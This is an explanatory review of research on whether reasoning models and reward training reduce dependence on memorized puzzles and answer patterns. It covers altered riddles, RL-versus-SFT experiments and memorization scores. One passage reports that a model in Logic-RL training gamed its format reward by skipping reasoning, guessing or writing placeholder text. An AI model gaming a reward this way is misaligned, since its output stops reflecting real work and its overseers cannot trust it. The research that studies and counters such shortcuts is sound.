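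McCoy and colleagues tested the effect of task frequency with five tasks, each with a common and a rare variant, such as sorting a list into alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order. The earlier models were much worse at some of the rare variants, while o1-preview did about equally well on both variants of every task. However, many of its scores were close to 100%, which left little room for a difference. The researchers therefore made two of the tasks harder, using only words that begin with "i" in the sorting task and less probable messages in the cipher task. On both harder tasks, o1-preview did better on the common variant than on the rare one.

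Its accuracy on acronyms was nearly the same for first letters (100%) and second letters (99.9%), but it used far more tokens on the second letters. Accuracy alone can therefore miss a difference in difficulty if the model compensates by using more tokens on the harder task.

McCoy and colleagues suggest two explanations for the remaining effects. Generating text may favour probable words even inside a chain of reasoning, and a model that considers several lines of reasoning may choose the one with the most plausible answer. They couldn't check either explanation because OpenAI did not show users o1's reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 does show its reasoning. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), the model decoded a shift cipher correctly but kept doubting the result because it "does not make sense in English". This fits the second explanation, though it is only one example.

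As in other comparisons of finished models, o1-preview's lead over the earlier ones can't be credited to reward training alone.

### Famous puzzles made easy

An island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

They can't. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the other by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. For all the chameleons to end up one colour, the other two counts would both have to reach zero, so they would have to differ by a multiple of 3 at the start. But the starting differences are 2, 2 and 4.

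Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, changed the 13 in the chameleon puzzle to 15. The answer is now yes, because the purple and yellow chameleons can pair off and all turn maroon. The researchers edited 97 well-known puzzles in this way to make the answers obvious, and called the results "unpuzzles". Human annotators graded the models' answers. Accuracy fell from 75% on the originals to 20% on the unpuzzles for GPT-4o, from 87% to 60% for o1, and from 88% to 74% for o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model. All ten models in this comparison did worse on the unpuzzles, even though they were easier.

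For 64 of the puzzles, the researchers also put the edited version into a new story. In one, the chameleons became football fans who switch to the third team whenever fans of two different teams meet. The table shows accuracy in percent for six of the nine models they tested on this subset.

| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, new story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66 | 36 | 48 |
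| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

The last two columns are the most informative comparison because the puzzles have the same logic and differ only in wording. All nine models did better with the new story, so the resemblance to the famous puzzle was probably misleading them. Scores rose by 19 points for GPT-4o, 9 for o1, and 5 (about three puzzles) for o3. In this subset, o3 did no worse on the edited puzzles than on the originals.

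The annotators also counted wrong answers that followed the original solution almost exactly. On the 97 edits, these made up 31 of GPT-4o's 78 errors and 22 of o1's 39. So o1 made half as many errors, but most of its errors followed the original solution.

Even a correct answer can depend on the old solution. On the edited chameleon puzzle, o1 worked through the original argument about multiples of 3, found that it no longer ruled out a single colour, and answered yes. An outcome reward would have given this answer full marks, although it left out the simpler solution, in which the purple and yellow chameleons pair off.

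Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, wrote 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles and tested eleven models. They report that the leading models were nearly perfect on the originals. On the altered versions, o3 solved 89, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 87 and GPT-4o 44. o3 solved 48 versions that GPT-4o did not, GPT-4o solved 3 that o3 did not, and both failed on 57.

Some of the reference answers are debatable. In one puzzle, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting its fur wet. The expected answer is that the dog is bald, and graders were instructed to reject other explanations, even plausible ones. Debatable answers make the absolute scores hard to interpret, but they matter less for the comparison between o3 and GPT-4o, which were graded with the same answer key.

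In both studies, the best reasoning models clearly beat GPT-4o, but they were also newer and differed from it in many other ways. The two Gemini 2.0 models in the table are more closely matched, and the thinking version scored 17 points lower than the other on the edited puzzles.

### Closer pairs of models

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more pairs of this kind in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, writing 80 altered puzzles based on ten classic ones. One resembles a famous problem about making room for a new guest in a full hotel with infinitely many rooms. It replaces the hotel with an infinite parking garage that is only partly full, so the attendant can send the new car to any empty space. Another is based on Fibonacci's rabbits, whose numbers grow from month to month, but in this version the first pair is permanently infertile. A reasoning model changed this to "temporarily infertile"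 and calculated the usual growth.

The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over 16 answers per puzzle. Each of the first four rows compares the same model with its thinking mode off and on. The last two rows compare an ordinary model with a reasoning model from the same family.

| Models | Ordinary, or thinking off | Reasoning, or thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5 | 38.0 |
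| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 52.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 | 65.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 54.0 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and QwQ-32B | 30.2 | 38.4 |

Thinking made performance much worse in three of the six pairs and made little difference in two. In the sixth, QwQ-32B did better than its ordinary counterpart. The reported margins of error are 3 to 5 points, but they may be too small, because 80 puzzles based on ten ideas are not 80 independent tests.

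Jang and colleagues base their main conclusion on a different measure, under which QwQ-32B falls slightly behind. This measure counts an answer only if another language model judges that its first 15 paragraphs show that the tested model had taken in the problem's conditions. The filter is questionable for comparing short and long answers, because the first 15 paragraphs of a short answer may contain the whole solution. It can therefore favour short answers that are already correct, a problem that plain accuracy avoids.

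They also altered 84 problems from two collections of competition mathematics, AIME and MATH500. On the MATH500 problems, thinking lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 47% to 31%. But some of these problems have faulty answer keys. One key lists x = −1 as a solution of (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2, although this makes the denominator zero. Another gives 1/36 as the smallest positive value of a fraction that can be as small as 1/84. A third problem is to find a least value that doesn't exist. These are three of the six examples in the paper's appendix, so the puzzles are probably better evidence than the mathematics problems.

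None of these pairs shows one model immediately before and after reward training. Both modes of Qwen3-32B use the same weights, so the comparison measures the effect of the thinking mode. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 share a pretrained model, but V3 had its own post-training.

Jang and colleagues came closer with a group of models that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5 using various rewards. One of them, Open-Reasoner-Zero, had learned from a simple reward for correct answers. Its 7-billion-parameter version solved 43% of the altered AIME problems and 41% of the altered MATH500 problems, while the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B solved 51% and 38%. The AIME difference is only slightly larger than the margin of error of either score, and the MATH500 difference is well within the margins. The title of the paper that introduced Open-Reasoner-Zero also says that its training started from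 the base model, meaning the model after pretraining, so the instruction-tuned version would be the wrong baseline.

### Riddles and dice in 2026

Newer models still have this problem. For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and altered each one to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and still leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which requires no trick because Monday is three days after Friday.

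Nine models answered every riddle ten times. They were right 84.9% of the time on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. The 100 human participants were right 50.5% of the time on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 99% to 30% and GPT-5.4 from 91% to 44%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, falling only from 98% to 91%. About nine in ten of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick.

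The researchers also measured how well each model had memorized the riddles by giving it the first 40% of the words and asking it to reproduce the rest exactly. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This links the errors to memorization more directly than a drop in accuracy does.

Fascendini and colleagues explicitly switched off thinking mode only for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and left the other models at their default settings. They report that no model used a thinking mode, but some may have done hidden reasoning before they answered. The results therefore don't show what long thinking would have changed, or why Gemini 3.1 Pro did so well.

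Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, tested models from eight companies on probability problems, running each model with and without explicit reasoning. The average score was 0.96 on 50 textbook exercises and 0.59 on 20 problems with counterintuitive answers. Reasoning generally helped on the counterintuitive problems, with Mistral Large 3 as the notable exception. The best score on these problems was 0.84, from ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning turned on.

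Models' accuracy fell by more than 20% on average when classic paradoxes were given a new story but kept the same mathematics. The models without reasoning did worst. The drop may underestimate the effect of the familiar wording, since some of the stronger models recognized the original problem behind the new story.

One of their problems reverses the answer to the Monty Hall problem. In the classic version, a car is behind one of three doors. A contestant who wants the car picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that doesn't hide the car. Switching to the remaining door then wins two times in three.

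In the reversed version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep that the contestant wants. The host can't tell the sheep apart and opens one of the other doors that has a sheep behind it, choosing at random if both do. The contestant sees that it is the ordinary sheep. There are three equally likely cases for the contestant's first choice:

| First choice | Chance that the host reveals the ordinary sheep |
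|---|---|
| Valuable sheep | 1 |
| Ordinary sheep | 0 |
| Car | 1/2 |

The first case is therefore twice as likely as the third, so the contestant wins two-thirds of the time by staying. Several models still gave the classic answer, which is to switch.

Explicit reasoning did not clearly protect models when the prompt suggested a wrong answer. The most harmful suggestions included an argument that another model had produced when it got the problem wrong. These lowered accuracy by an average of 34% relative to the score without a suggestion.

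Both papers tested models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so the leading models of late 2026 could have different results. Gemini 3.1 Pro already avoided a large drop on altered riddles.

### Could the edit be a typing error?

People who ask about a famous puzzle sometimes copy it incorrectly, so a model that notices an odd condition might do well to answer the question they probably meant. One puzzle from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues shows why this objection deserves attention. In the original, three ants at the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random, and the probability that at least two collide is 3/4. In the altered version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", which makes the probability zero. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4. One of them explained that it read the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". This is a fairly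 natural correction, since nobody can choose at random from a single option.

Jang and colleagues tested the objection by telling Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typing errors and that it had to follow the instructions. They tried three versions of this hint on the altered mathematics problems. The best version raised accuracy on AIME from 30% to 43%, about the same as with thinking turned off. On MATH500, it raised accuracy from 31% to 41%, compared with 47% with thinking turned off. The other two versions helped less.

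The suspicion of an error may therefore explain much of the harm that thinking did on these problems. It doesn't explain all of the failures, because accuracy stayed below 50% even with the best hint. The faulty answer keys must account for some of the rest. Jang and colleagues did not test the hints on the puzzles, where thinking had done the most harm.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues gave models broader instructions not to rely on memorized solutions or assume a standard interpretation. Five open models improved by 5 to 10 points, but the best solved only 56% of the altered puzzles.

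The human results are weaker evidence against the objection than they seem, because the researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew a riddle. The remaining participants usually took the altered riddles literally, but people who have never heard of the cowboy's horse have no reason to suspect that "Monday" should be "Friday". A fairer comparison would use people who know the originals well.

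The objection that the old answer is a reasonable guess about the user's intention is weakest when nothing in the text looks wrong. An island with 15 purple chameleons is no stranger than one with 13, so only someone who remembers the original number could suspect a mistake. The objection is also weak when the text rules out the familiar reading. Jang and colleagues describe a prompt stating that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The model treated this statement as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi. Such a guess still depends on surface patterns, because it comes from the prompt's resemblance to a familiar text. A model could also point out a possible mistake and still answer the question as written.

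### Longer thinking or different weights?

Reasoning models have different weights from ordinary models and also write more before answering. Their better scores might come from the extra writing alone. If so, the underlying model could depend on familiar text as much as before and just have more chances to catch its mistakes.

Changing how long a model thinks, without changing its weights, can greatly raise or lower its accuracy. Jang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-32B after a set number of tokens and made it answer at once. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, it solved 51% of the altered AIME problems, compared with 30% when it could think freely. On the original AIME problems, the same limit reduced its accuracy from 73% to 29%. By contrast, OpenAI's o4-mini did better on altered problems when it thought more, with accuracy on the altered MATH500 problems rising from 27% at the lowest effort setting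 to 39% at the highest.

The difference may arise because some altered problems still require work. Avena and colleagues' counterintuitive probability problems need a calculation, and reasoning generally helped there. The answer to the half-empty garage puzzle is obvious, so further thinking mostly gives the model a chance to return to the famous version. This would also fit the results for the two Gemini 2.0 models on the unpuzzles, but it doesn't explain why thinking made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash on the altered puzzles.

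These experiments can't show what reward training did to the weights. Qwen3-32B uses the same fully trained weights whether its thinking mode is on or off, so turning it off doesn't show how the model performed before reward training. Separating the two explanations would require comparing a model before and after reward training with equal numbers of tokens, which none of these studies did.

More thinking also doesn't guarantee that a model will keep a correct solution. *TuringSpace* (November 2026) examines how open-weight thinking models reason about interactive visual puzzles. In 58 attempts, the model started from a wrong belief and then worked out the right solution, but in 36 of them it went back to the wrong belief. In 89% of those 36 attempts, it based its decision on an assumption about how such puzzles usually work. The rate may be different for written puzzles.

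## Reward training compared with imitation when the rules change

To isolate the effect of reward training, researchers can train one copy of a model with rewards and another by imitation, then test both on altered problems. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL), and the title of their paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, became a slogan. Later experiments support part of the slogan, but they also show that the result depends heavily on which solutions the model imitates and how the test checks answers.

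### New values for the face cards

Chu and colleagues used a card game in which the model gets four playing cards and must write a formula that equals 24, using each card's number exactly once. The prompt gives the values of the face cards. In training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one face card.

If a king counts as 10, a model can make 24 from an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king with 10 × 3 × 1 − 6. If the king counts as 13, the same formula gives 33, and the model has to find another one, such as (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3. The game's logic stays the same, but a model can fail the new version either because it still treats the king as 10 or because it interprets the rule correctly but struggles with numbers above 10, which never came up in training.

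The second task is to follow written directions through a city. During training, the model names each turn by a compass direction, such as "northeast". In the test, it must answer "left", "right", "slightly left" or "slightly right". This change may require less new reasoning than the one in the card game. In one of the paper's examples, the directions include "turn left to face east", which contains the correct word under either rule.

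Each task had a text version and a version with images. The researchers first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with SFT on the original rule. They then continued from this checkpoint with either RL or more SFT, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows the results under the changed rule. The card game figures are the percentage of hands solved, and the navigation figures are the percentage of individual steps that were correct.

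| Test with the changed rule | Shared starting point | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

In all four cases, RL improved the result and more SFT made it worse. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% in text navigation probably doesn't reflect a loss of navigational skill, because a model that kept answering in compass directions would fail nearly every turn under the new rule, however well it understood the route. Chu and colleagues report that an overtrained model did fall back on the training rule in this way.

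The gain in accuracy per step in text navigation can produce a larger gain in completed routes, because one wrong step makes the whole route fail. If errors were independent, a model with 80.8% accuracy per step would complete 12% of ten-step routes, and one with 91.8% would complete 43%. But in the version with images, neither method completed more than 1% of the routes.

In the card game, the reward-trained model still failed on 85% of the hands, even with up to five attempts at each hand and a checker that flagged the formula as wrong after each failed attempt. The prompt may be partly responsible. In the paper's appendix, the prompt for the new rule first gives the face cards the values 11, 12 and 13, but then lists them as 10 in its description of the output. If the real test used this wording, the contradiction would have lowered the scores of all the models.

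### The starting checkpoint and the checker's feedback

Reward training in these experiments depended on the SFT that came before it. When Chu and colleagues applied RL to the card game without any SFT, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling answers from which the checker could not extract a formula. RL also failed after too much SFT. It could not restore the performance of a navigation checkpoint that already got less than 1% of its steps right under the new rule. The starting checkpoints in the table could still follow a new rule some of the time. RL strengthened that ability and further SFT destroyed it, but the experiment doesn't show that RL can create it.

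RL also helped more when the model could try each hand again after feedback from the checker. For the same amount of computation, RL raised success on the new card rule by 0.48 percentage points given one attempt per hand, 2.15 given three, 2.99 given five and 5.99 given ten. The SFT copy had learned from single correct answers and had never seen a failed attempt or a message from the checker, so the main comparison changes both the learning method and the kind of experience the model gets.

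Chu and colleagues tried to rule this out by running SFT on examples that included errors and the checker's messages. Success on the new rule still declined, and they conclude that memorization comes from SFT itself rather than from its data. One additional dataset can't support such a general conclusion. In the answers the paper shows, the model lists the cards and their values and then gives a formula, with no reasoning in between, so training on such answers gives a model no examples of how to find the formula.

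Another test changed only the colour of the cards, a pure surface change. Before this training, the model solved 23.6% of hands with red cards. After training on black cards, the RL copy solved 41.2% and the SFT copy solved 13.7%. But the SFT copies also did badly on the black cards they had trained on, and none of the SFT runs, across a range of settings, showed a trend that rose beyond 30%. The SFT copy's low score on red cards may therefore reflect a general difficulty with reading cards from images more than a dependence on colour.

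### Logic puzzles with one more speaker

*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used RL to train an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on fewer than 5,000 generated knights-and-knaves puzzles, each with three to seven speakers. The model gained 2 points if it identified every speaker correctly and lost 1.5 points if it got any wrong. It also gained or lost 1 point depending on whether its layout separated the reasoning from the answer.

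Under early versions of the layout rule, the model skipped the reasoning, guessed repeatedly, or wrote phrases like "thinking process here" in place of it. The researchers tightened the rule each time they found such a shortcut.

The final model improved at every puzzle size:

| Speakers | Accuracy before RL | Accuracy after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
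| 5 | 0.11 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.91 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.89 |

The model reached an accuracy of 0.67 on eight-speaker puzzles, which were outside its training range. Neither a stored seven-speaker template nor blind guessing could produce that accuracy, so this is good evidence that the model learned a procedure it could extend. Accuracy fell by 0.11 from six speakers to seven and by 0.13 from seven to eight, so there was no sudden drop at the edge of the training range. However, the eight-speaker puzzles came from the same generator and used the same kinds of statement, so they don't test whether the procedure carries over to an unfamiliar story or to problems that need a new method.

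The comparison also doesn't control for answer length, which grew from about 500 tokens to about 2,000 during training, so some of the improvement may come from the extra writing. However, Xie, Gao and colleagues describe one run in which answers grew longer without becoming more accurate, and another in which accuracy rose while answers became slightly shorter.

Imitation can also teach a model a lot about these puzzles. In their 2024 study, Xie, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on only the answers to 10,000 eight-speaker puzzles. Its accuracy on new eight-speaker puzzles rose from near zero to 52%. GPT-4o-mini is a different model, and it trained on puzzles the same size as those in the test, so this figure can't be compared directly with 0.67.

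### A score for memorization

Xie, Gao and colleagues compared RL with imitation using the memorization score from the 2024 study, accuracy × (1 − consistency), calculated on the training puzzles. If a model solves 80 of 100 training puzzles, and still solves 60 of those 80 after a small edit, its consistency is 60/80 = 0.75 and its score is 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20. The score is the share of all the puzzles that the model solved originally but failed after the edit.

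*Logic-RL* edited puzzles in two ways, by reordering the statements, which leaves the answer the same, and by replacing a statement. In the paper's example of a replacement, Oliver says, "Oliver is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave." Zoey must be a knave whether Oliver is a knight and this is true, or he is a knave and it is false. In the original puzzle, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, which is a lie, so he is a knight. In the edited version, she says that Oliver or Zoey is a knight, which is also a lie, so both are knaves. A model that repeated the original answer to the edited puzzle would be wrong about Oliver.

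For imitation, the researchers used rejection-sampled fine-tuning, in which they sampled many answers from the original model, kept the shortest correct answer to each puzzle, and fine-tuned the model on those. This raised accuracy on new puzzles slightly, while the memorization score on the training puzzles rose quickly. RL reached a much higher accuracy on new puzzles, and its memorization score rose little or fell. At equal memorization scores, the RL model was far more accurate on new puzzles.

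The difference in accuracy is clear, but the memorization score is harder to interpret, because ordinary mistakes also raise it. If a model memorizes nothing and solves each puzzle, original or edited, with probability p, its expected score is p(1 − p), the probability that it solves an original and fails the edited copy. The score is 0.25 for a model that is right half the time and 0.09 for one that is right nine times in ten. A model's score can therefore fall as it becomes more reliable, even if it memorizes just as much.

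The memorization score can also rise while a model becomes more robust. If accuracy on the training puzzles goes from 40% to 100% and the share of solved puzzles lost after the edit falls from 70% to 50%, the score rises from 0.28 to 0.50. Xie, Huang and colleagues found that as SFT went on, Llama3-8B lost a smaller share of its solved puzzles after an edit, but its score increased. Some of their scores are too high for random mistakes to explain, such as Llama3-8B's score of about 0.8 on the training puzzles when knights became the liars.

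The two methods in *Logic-RL* also learned from very different solutions. Rejection-sampled fine-tuning used samples from the original model, which solved only 2% of seven-speaker puzzles, so the training data would have included few correct solutions to the hard ones. Keeping the shortest correct answers also favours lucky guesses over careful derivations. RL kept drawing new samples from a model that was improving and writing longer answers. Fine-tuning might have done better with solutions like those the RL model wrote later in training.

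### Ability and obedience

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) asked whether models lose the ability to solve a task after SFT or merely fail to follow the new instruction. They repeated the card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. The moves were always called up, down, left and right in training, but the test prompt gave them other names, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4. This is a surface change because the best move stays the same.

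After SFT on correct moves without any reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of the puzzles with the usual names and none with new names. Lin and colleagues used two checks to find out why. The first was whether the model's answers used the permitted names, even if the move was bad. Early in SFT the answers usually did, but they soon stopped doing so.

For the second check, the researchers wrote a deliberately false prompt that told the model to answer with numbers, while the scoring program accepted only the old words. Qwen now solved 93% of the puzzles and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 90%. The models could still solve Sokoban but were ignoring the line that named the moves. That line had been the same in every training example, so a model could ignore it and still imitate the examples equally well.

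An outcome reward wouldn't have penalized this shortcut either if the line had never changed. RL may instead preserve a model's habit of reading instructions because it changes the model less. Lin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which RL moved models less far from their starting point than SFT did. When they added penalties that kept the SFT model close to its starting point, its performance under new instructions improved.

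Varying the prompt worked better. For every Sokoban example, the researchers named the four moves with random words and explained the names in the prompt. After this training, Qwen solved between 84% and 92% of the puzzles with unfamiliar names, and it solved none under the false prompt.

The card game shows that failure to follow instructions was only part of the problem. The table gives the percentage of hands that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved. "Reasoning" means the model imitated worked solutions instead of formulas alone. The RL model also started from a brief round of SFT on worked solutions.

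| Training | Face cards as 10 (as in training) | Face cards as 5 | Face cards as 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SFT, answers only, varied prompts | 82 | 64 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT, reasoning | 96 | 91 | 86 | 18 |
| SFT, reasoning, varied prompts | 97 | 93 | 89 | 23 |
| RL | 92 | 87 | 76 | 37 |

When the face cards count as 5, every number is familiar from training, and varied prompts alone raise success from 0% to 64%. With the values 11, 12 and 13, which Chu and colleagues had used, varied prompts raise it only to 6%. These numbers are unfamiliar, and the model handles them only after learning to reason before it answers. Qwen shows the same pattern on these values, with 6% for answers only, 7% with varied prompts and 86% with reasoning. Success in the original experiment may therefore have collapsed both because the model ignored the instruction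 and because the solutions lacked reasoning.

In the same table, Lin and colleagues' RL-trained Llama and Qwen models solved 76% and 80% of the hands, which suggests that 15% was far from the limit of what RL can do in this game. They used different base models and a different RL algorithm, GRPO, and their models wrote out their reasoning, so the improvement can't be attributed to any single change.

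Lin and colleagues conclude that SFT with varied prompts and reasoning matches or surpasses RL, but their comparison has weaknesses. They chose the best checkpoint for each method partly by its scores on the altered tests, which hides any later collapse in performance. The RL models apparently trained without the varied prompts. The RL baseline was also weak in places, with Llama solving only 43% of the ordinary Sokoban puzzles after RL. On five-card hands, a structural change, Llama did better with RL than with any kind of SFT, although Qwen did not.

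When both methods use the fixed prompt, neither is clearly better. SFT on reasoning beat RL for both models when the face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13. But when the Sokoban moves were named with arbitrary symbols, Qwen solved 55% of the puzzles after RL and 22% after SFT on reasoning.

### An equal number of solutions

RL usually gives a model more material to learn from than SFT does, because the model produces several answers to every question. To examine how much this matters, Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics questions, with eight rollouts per question. They trained other copies by SFT on increasing numbers of solutions, and tested all the models on twelve benchmarks outside mathematics, in areas such as science, planning and flight booking.

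The smallest SFT datasets had one correct solution for each question that they covered. The next had about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as the model had produced during RL. The largest matched the total number of rollouts, about 138,000, by adding some 98,000 solutions with wrong final answers. With this largest dataset, SFT transferred about as well as RL:

| Model | Average on the twelve benchmarks |
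|---|---|
| Before training | 33.8 |
| RL | 43.8 |
| SFT on solutions from the RL model | 43.7 |
| SFT on 90% from the RL model, 10% from Qwen3-14B | 44.4 |
| SFT on solutions from Qwen3-14B | 36.7 |

Hou and colleagues say that the mixed dataset generalizes better than RL, but the evidence is weak, and a tie is the safer reading. Each average has a standard error of about 0.4, so the lead of 0.6 is about the size of the uncertainty in the difference. The standard errors also leave out the variation between training runs, and trying several mixtures gave the researchers more chances to find one that beat RL by luck. When they repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was half and half, and it scored 42.6 to RL's 42.5.

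Imitating wrong solutions helps, possibly because their intermediate steps are often correct. Two language models graded samples of these solutions and judged the steps to be entirely or mostly correct in 91% and 82% of cases. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong solutions with additional correct ones left the average almost unchanged, at 43.4.

Hou and colleagues think the larger datasets help because they contain more ways of solving a problem. They used a language model to sort the methods in the solutions into 138 types. One solution per question from the RL model covered 101 types, and eight per question covered 132. They also trained a model on data without the solutions that used rarer methods. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, that model gave 40 correct answers that used a rare method, compared with 108 from the model trained on the full range.

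They also prove a related result for a tiny model with a single attention layer. Each question has K correct answers, each reached by a different method, and one method dominates the solutions used for SFT. If a method makes up at least 1/log K of those solutions, the SFT model can solve new problems that require it, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/K³. If its share is at most 1/K, the model gives the right answer to such problems a probability of at most one half. RL learns every method equally well because every correct answer earns the same reward. But the proof assumes that RL uses the exact expected reward. In practice, RL estimates it from a few rollouts per question, which can miss a rare method.

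Other work also links poor transfer to the conditions of SFT. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) replicated the weak transfer from mathematics to other subjects after short training, but reports a different outcome after longer training. In experiments by Hou and colleagues, longer training did not fully substitute for more solutions. Training three times on the 39,000 correct solutions took nearly as much computation as training on the full dataset, but the model transferred less well. A survey from October 2026, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, also suggests that poor transfer may reflect unfavourable training conditions rather than an inherent weakness of SFT.

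These results weaken the claim that imitation must lead to memorization. They don't show that reward training is unnecessary, because in both replies the successful SFT used solutions that RL had helped to produce. Hou and colleagues' best datasets came mostly or entirely from the RL model itself, and training on the same number of solutions from the larger Qwen3-14B gave an average score 7 points lower. Lin and colleagues took their worked solutions from a Qwen3-8B model that they had first trained with RL on the same task.

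### Better reasoning or readable answers?

RL raised the average score across the twelve benchmarks by 10 points, but gains varied widely between benchmarks. The table separates the four benchmarks with the largest gains from the other eight. Its SFT columns show models trained on one solution per question, whose results Hou and colleagues report separately.

| Benchmark | Before training | RL | SFT, solutions from the RL model | SFT, solutions from Qwen3-14B |
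|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 9.2 | 45.7 | 19.4 | 1.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 10.9 | 42.9 | 33.8 | 42.1 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 23.3 | 50.1 | 58.0 | 45.3 |
| MMLU-Pro+ | 21.0 | 31.8 | 13.8 | 0.8 |
| Average of the other eight | 42.6 | 44.3 | 42.5 | 41.2 |

The MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so random guessing would score about 10%. The untrained model scored slightly below that, and the model that imitated Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%. Such a low score is more likely to have occurred because the scoring program could not find an answer in the expected form than because the model lacked knowledge. The training prompt asked the models to put their final answer in a box, as is usual in mathematics, and a program that looks for a different form would miss it.

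If so, RL could have raised the score without improving the model's reasoning. Suppose a model picks the right option 45.7% of the time, but the program can read only one answer in five. Its score would be about 9%, almost exactly the score of the untrained model. Making every answer readable would raise the score to 45.7%.

Answer format could explain at most roughly four fifths of RL's total gain, which is the combined share from MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard and ACPBench. MMLU-Pro alone accounts for 30%. The true share is probably lower, because a model that learns to reason at length should also do better on these benchmarks, and ACPBench shows no obvious sign of unreadable answers. On the eight benchmarks at the bottom of the table, RL gained 1.7 points on average.

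Format could also explain much of the gap between RL and SFT. The RL model scored 5 points higher on average than the model fine-tuned on its own solutions, but nearly three quarters of that lead came from MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+. On the other eight benchmarks, the lead averaged 1.8 points. SFT may have taught the fine-tuned model a rigid way of presenting answers while leaving most of its reasoning intact, much as the Sokoban models kept their skill but stopped using the names in the prompt.

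A model that depends on a particular answer format is still relying on a surface pattern, and a user who asks for a different format will notice. Being unable to reason about an unfamiliar problem is a different failure, but a single accuracy figure can't distinguish the two. Counting the unreadable answers, or having a person or another model grade the content of each answer, would show how much of the 10-point gain came from better reasoning.

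## The same calculation in an unfamiliar story

With most language models, outside researchers can't tell whether a story or problem type is new to the model. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, removed this uncertainty by training small models from scratch on computer-generated arithmetic word problems. The models had 100 million parameters, compared with 7 billion in the experiments above. Pretraining used 10 billion tokens, and reward training with GRPO used about 200,000 problems. Because the researchers chose all the data, they could vary the pretraining data and measure what reward training then added.

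### One calculation, two stories

Each problem starts as a dependency graph, a set of quantities with arrows from each quantity to the ones that depend on it. Suppose the first quantity is 4, the second is twice the first, and the third is the sum of the first two. Arrows then run from the first quantity to the second, and from both to the third. The task is to find the third quantity, which is 12.

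A template then turns the graph into text. As a zoo problem, it could read: "South Zoo has 4 lions and twice as many elephants as lions. It has no other animals. How many animals does it have?" As a school problem, it could read: "Westhaven has 4 primary schools and twice as many high schools as primary schools. It has no other schools. How many schools does it have?"

Both versions need a multiplication and an addition, so replacing the zoo with the schools is a surface change. Adding a third operation would be a structural change. Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of operations, which ranged from 2 to 20. Their templates can also differ in which relationships they state and which they leave implicit, so changing the story can alter slightly more than the nouns.

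The scoring is unusually strict. A program splits the model's solution into steps and compares them with the graph. The solution can include extra steps, but it must define every quantity, calculate each one from the right quantities, get each value right and reach the correct final answer.

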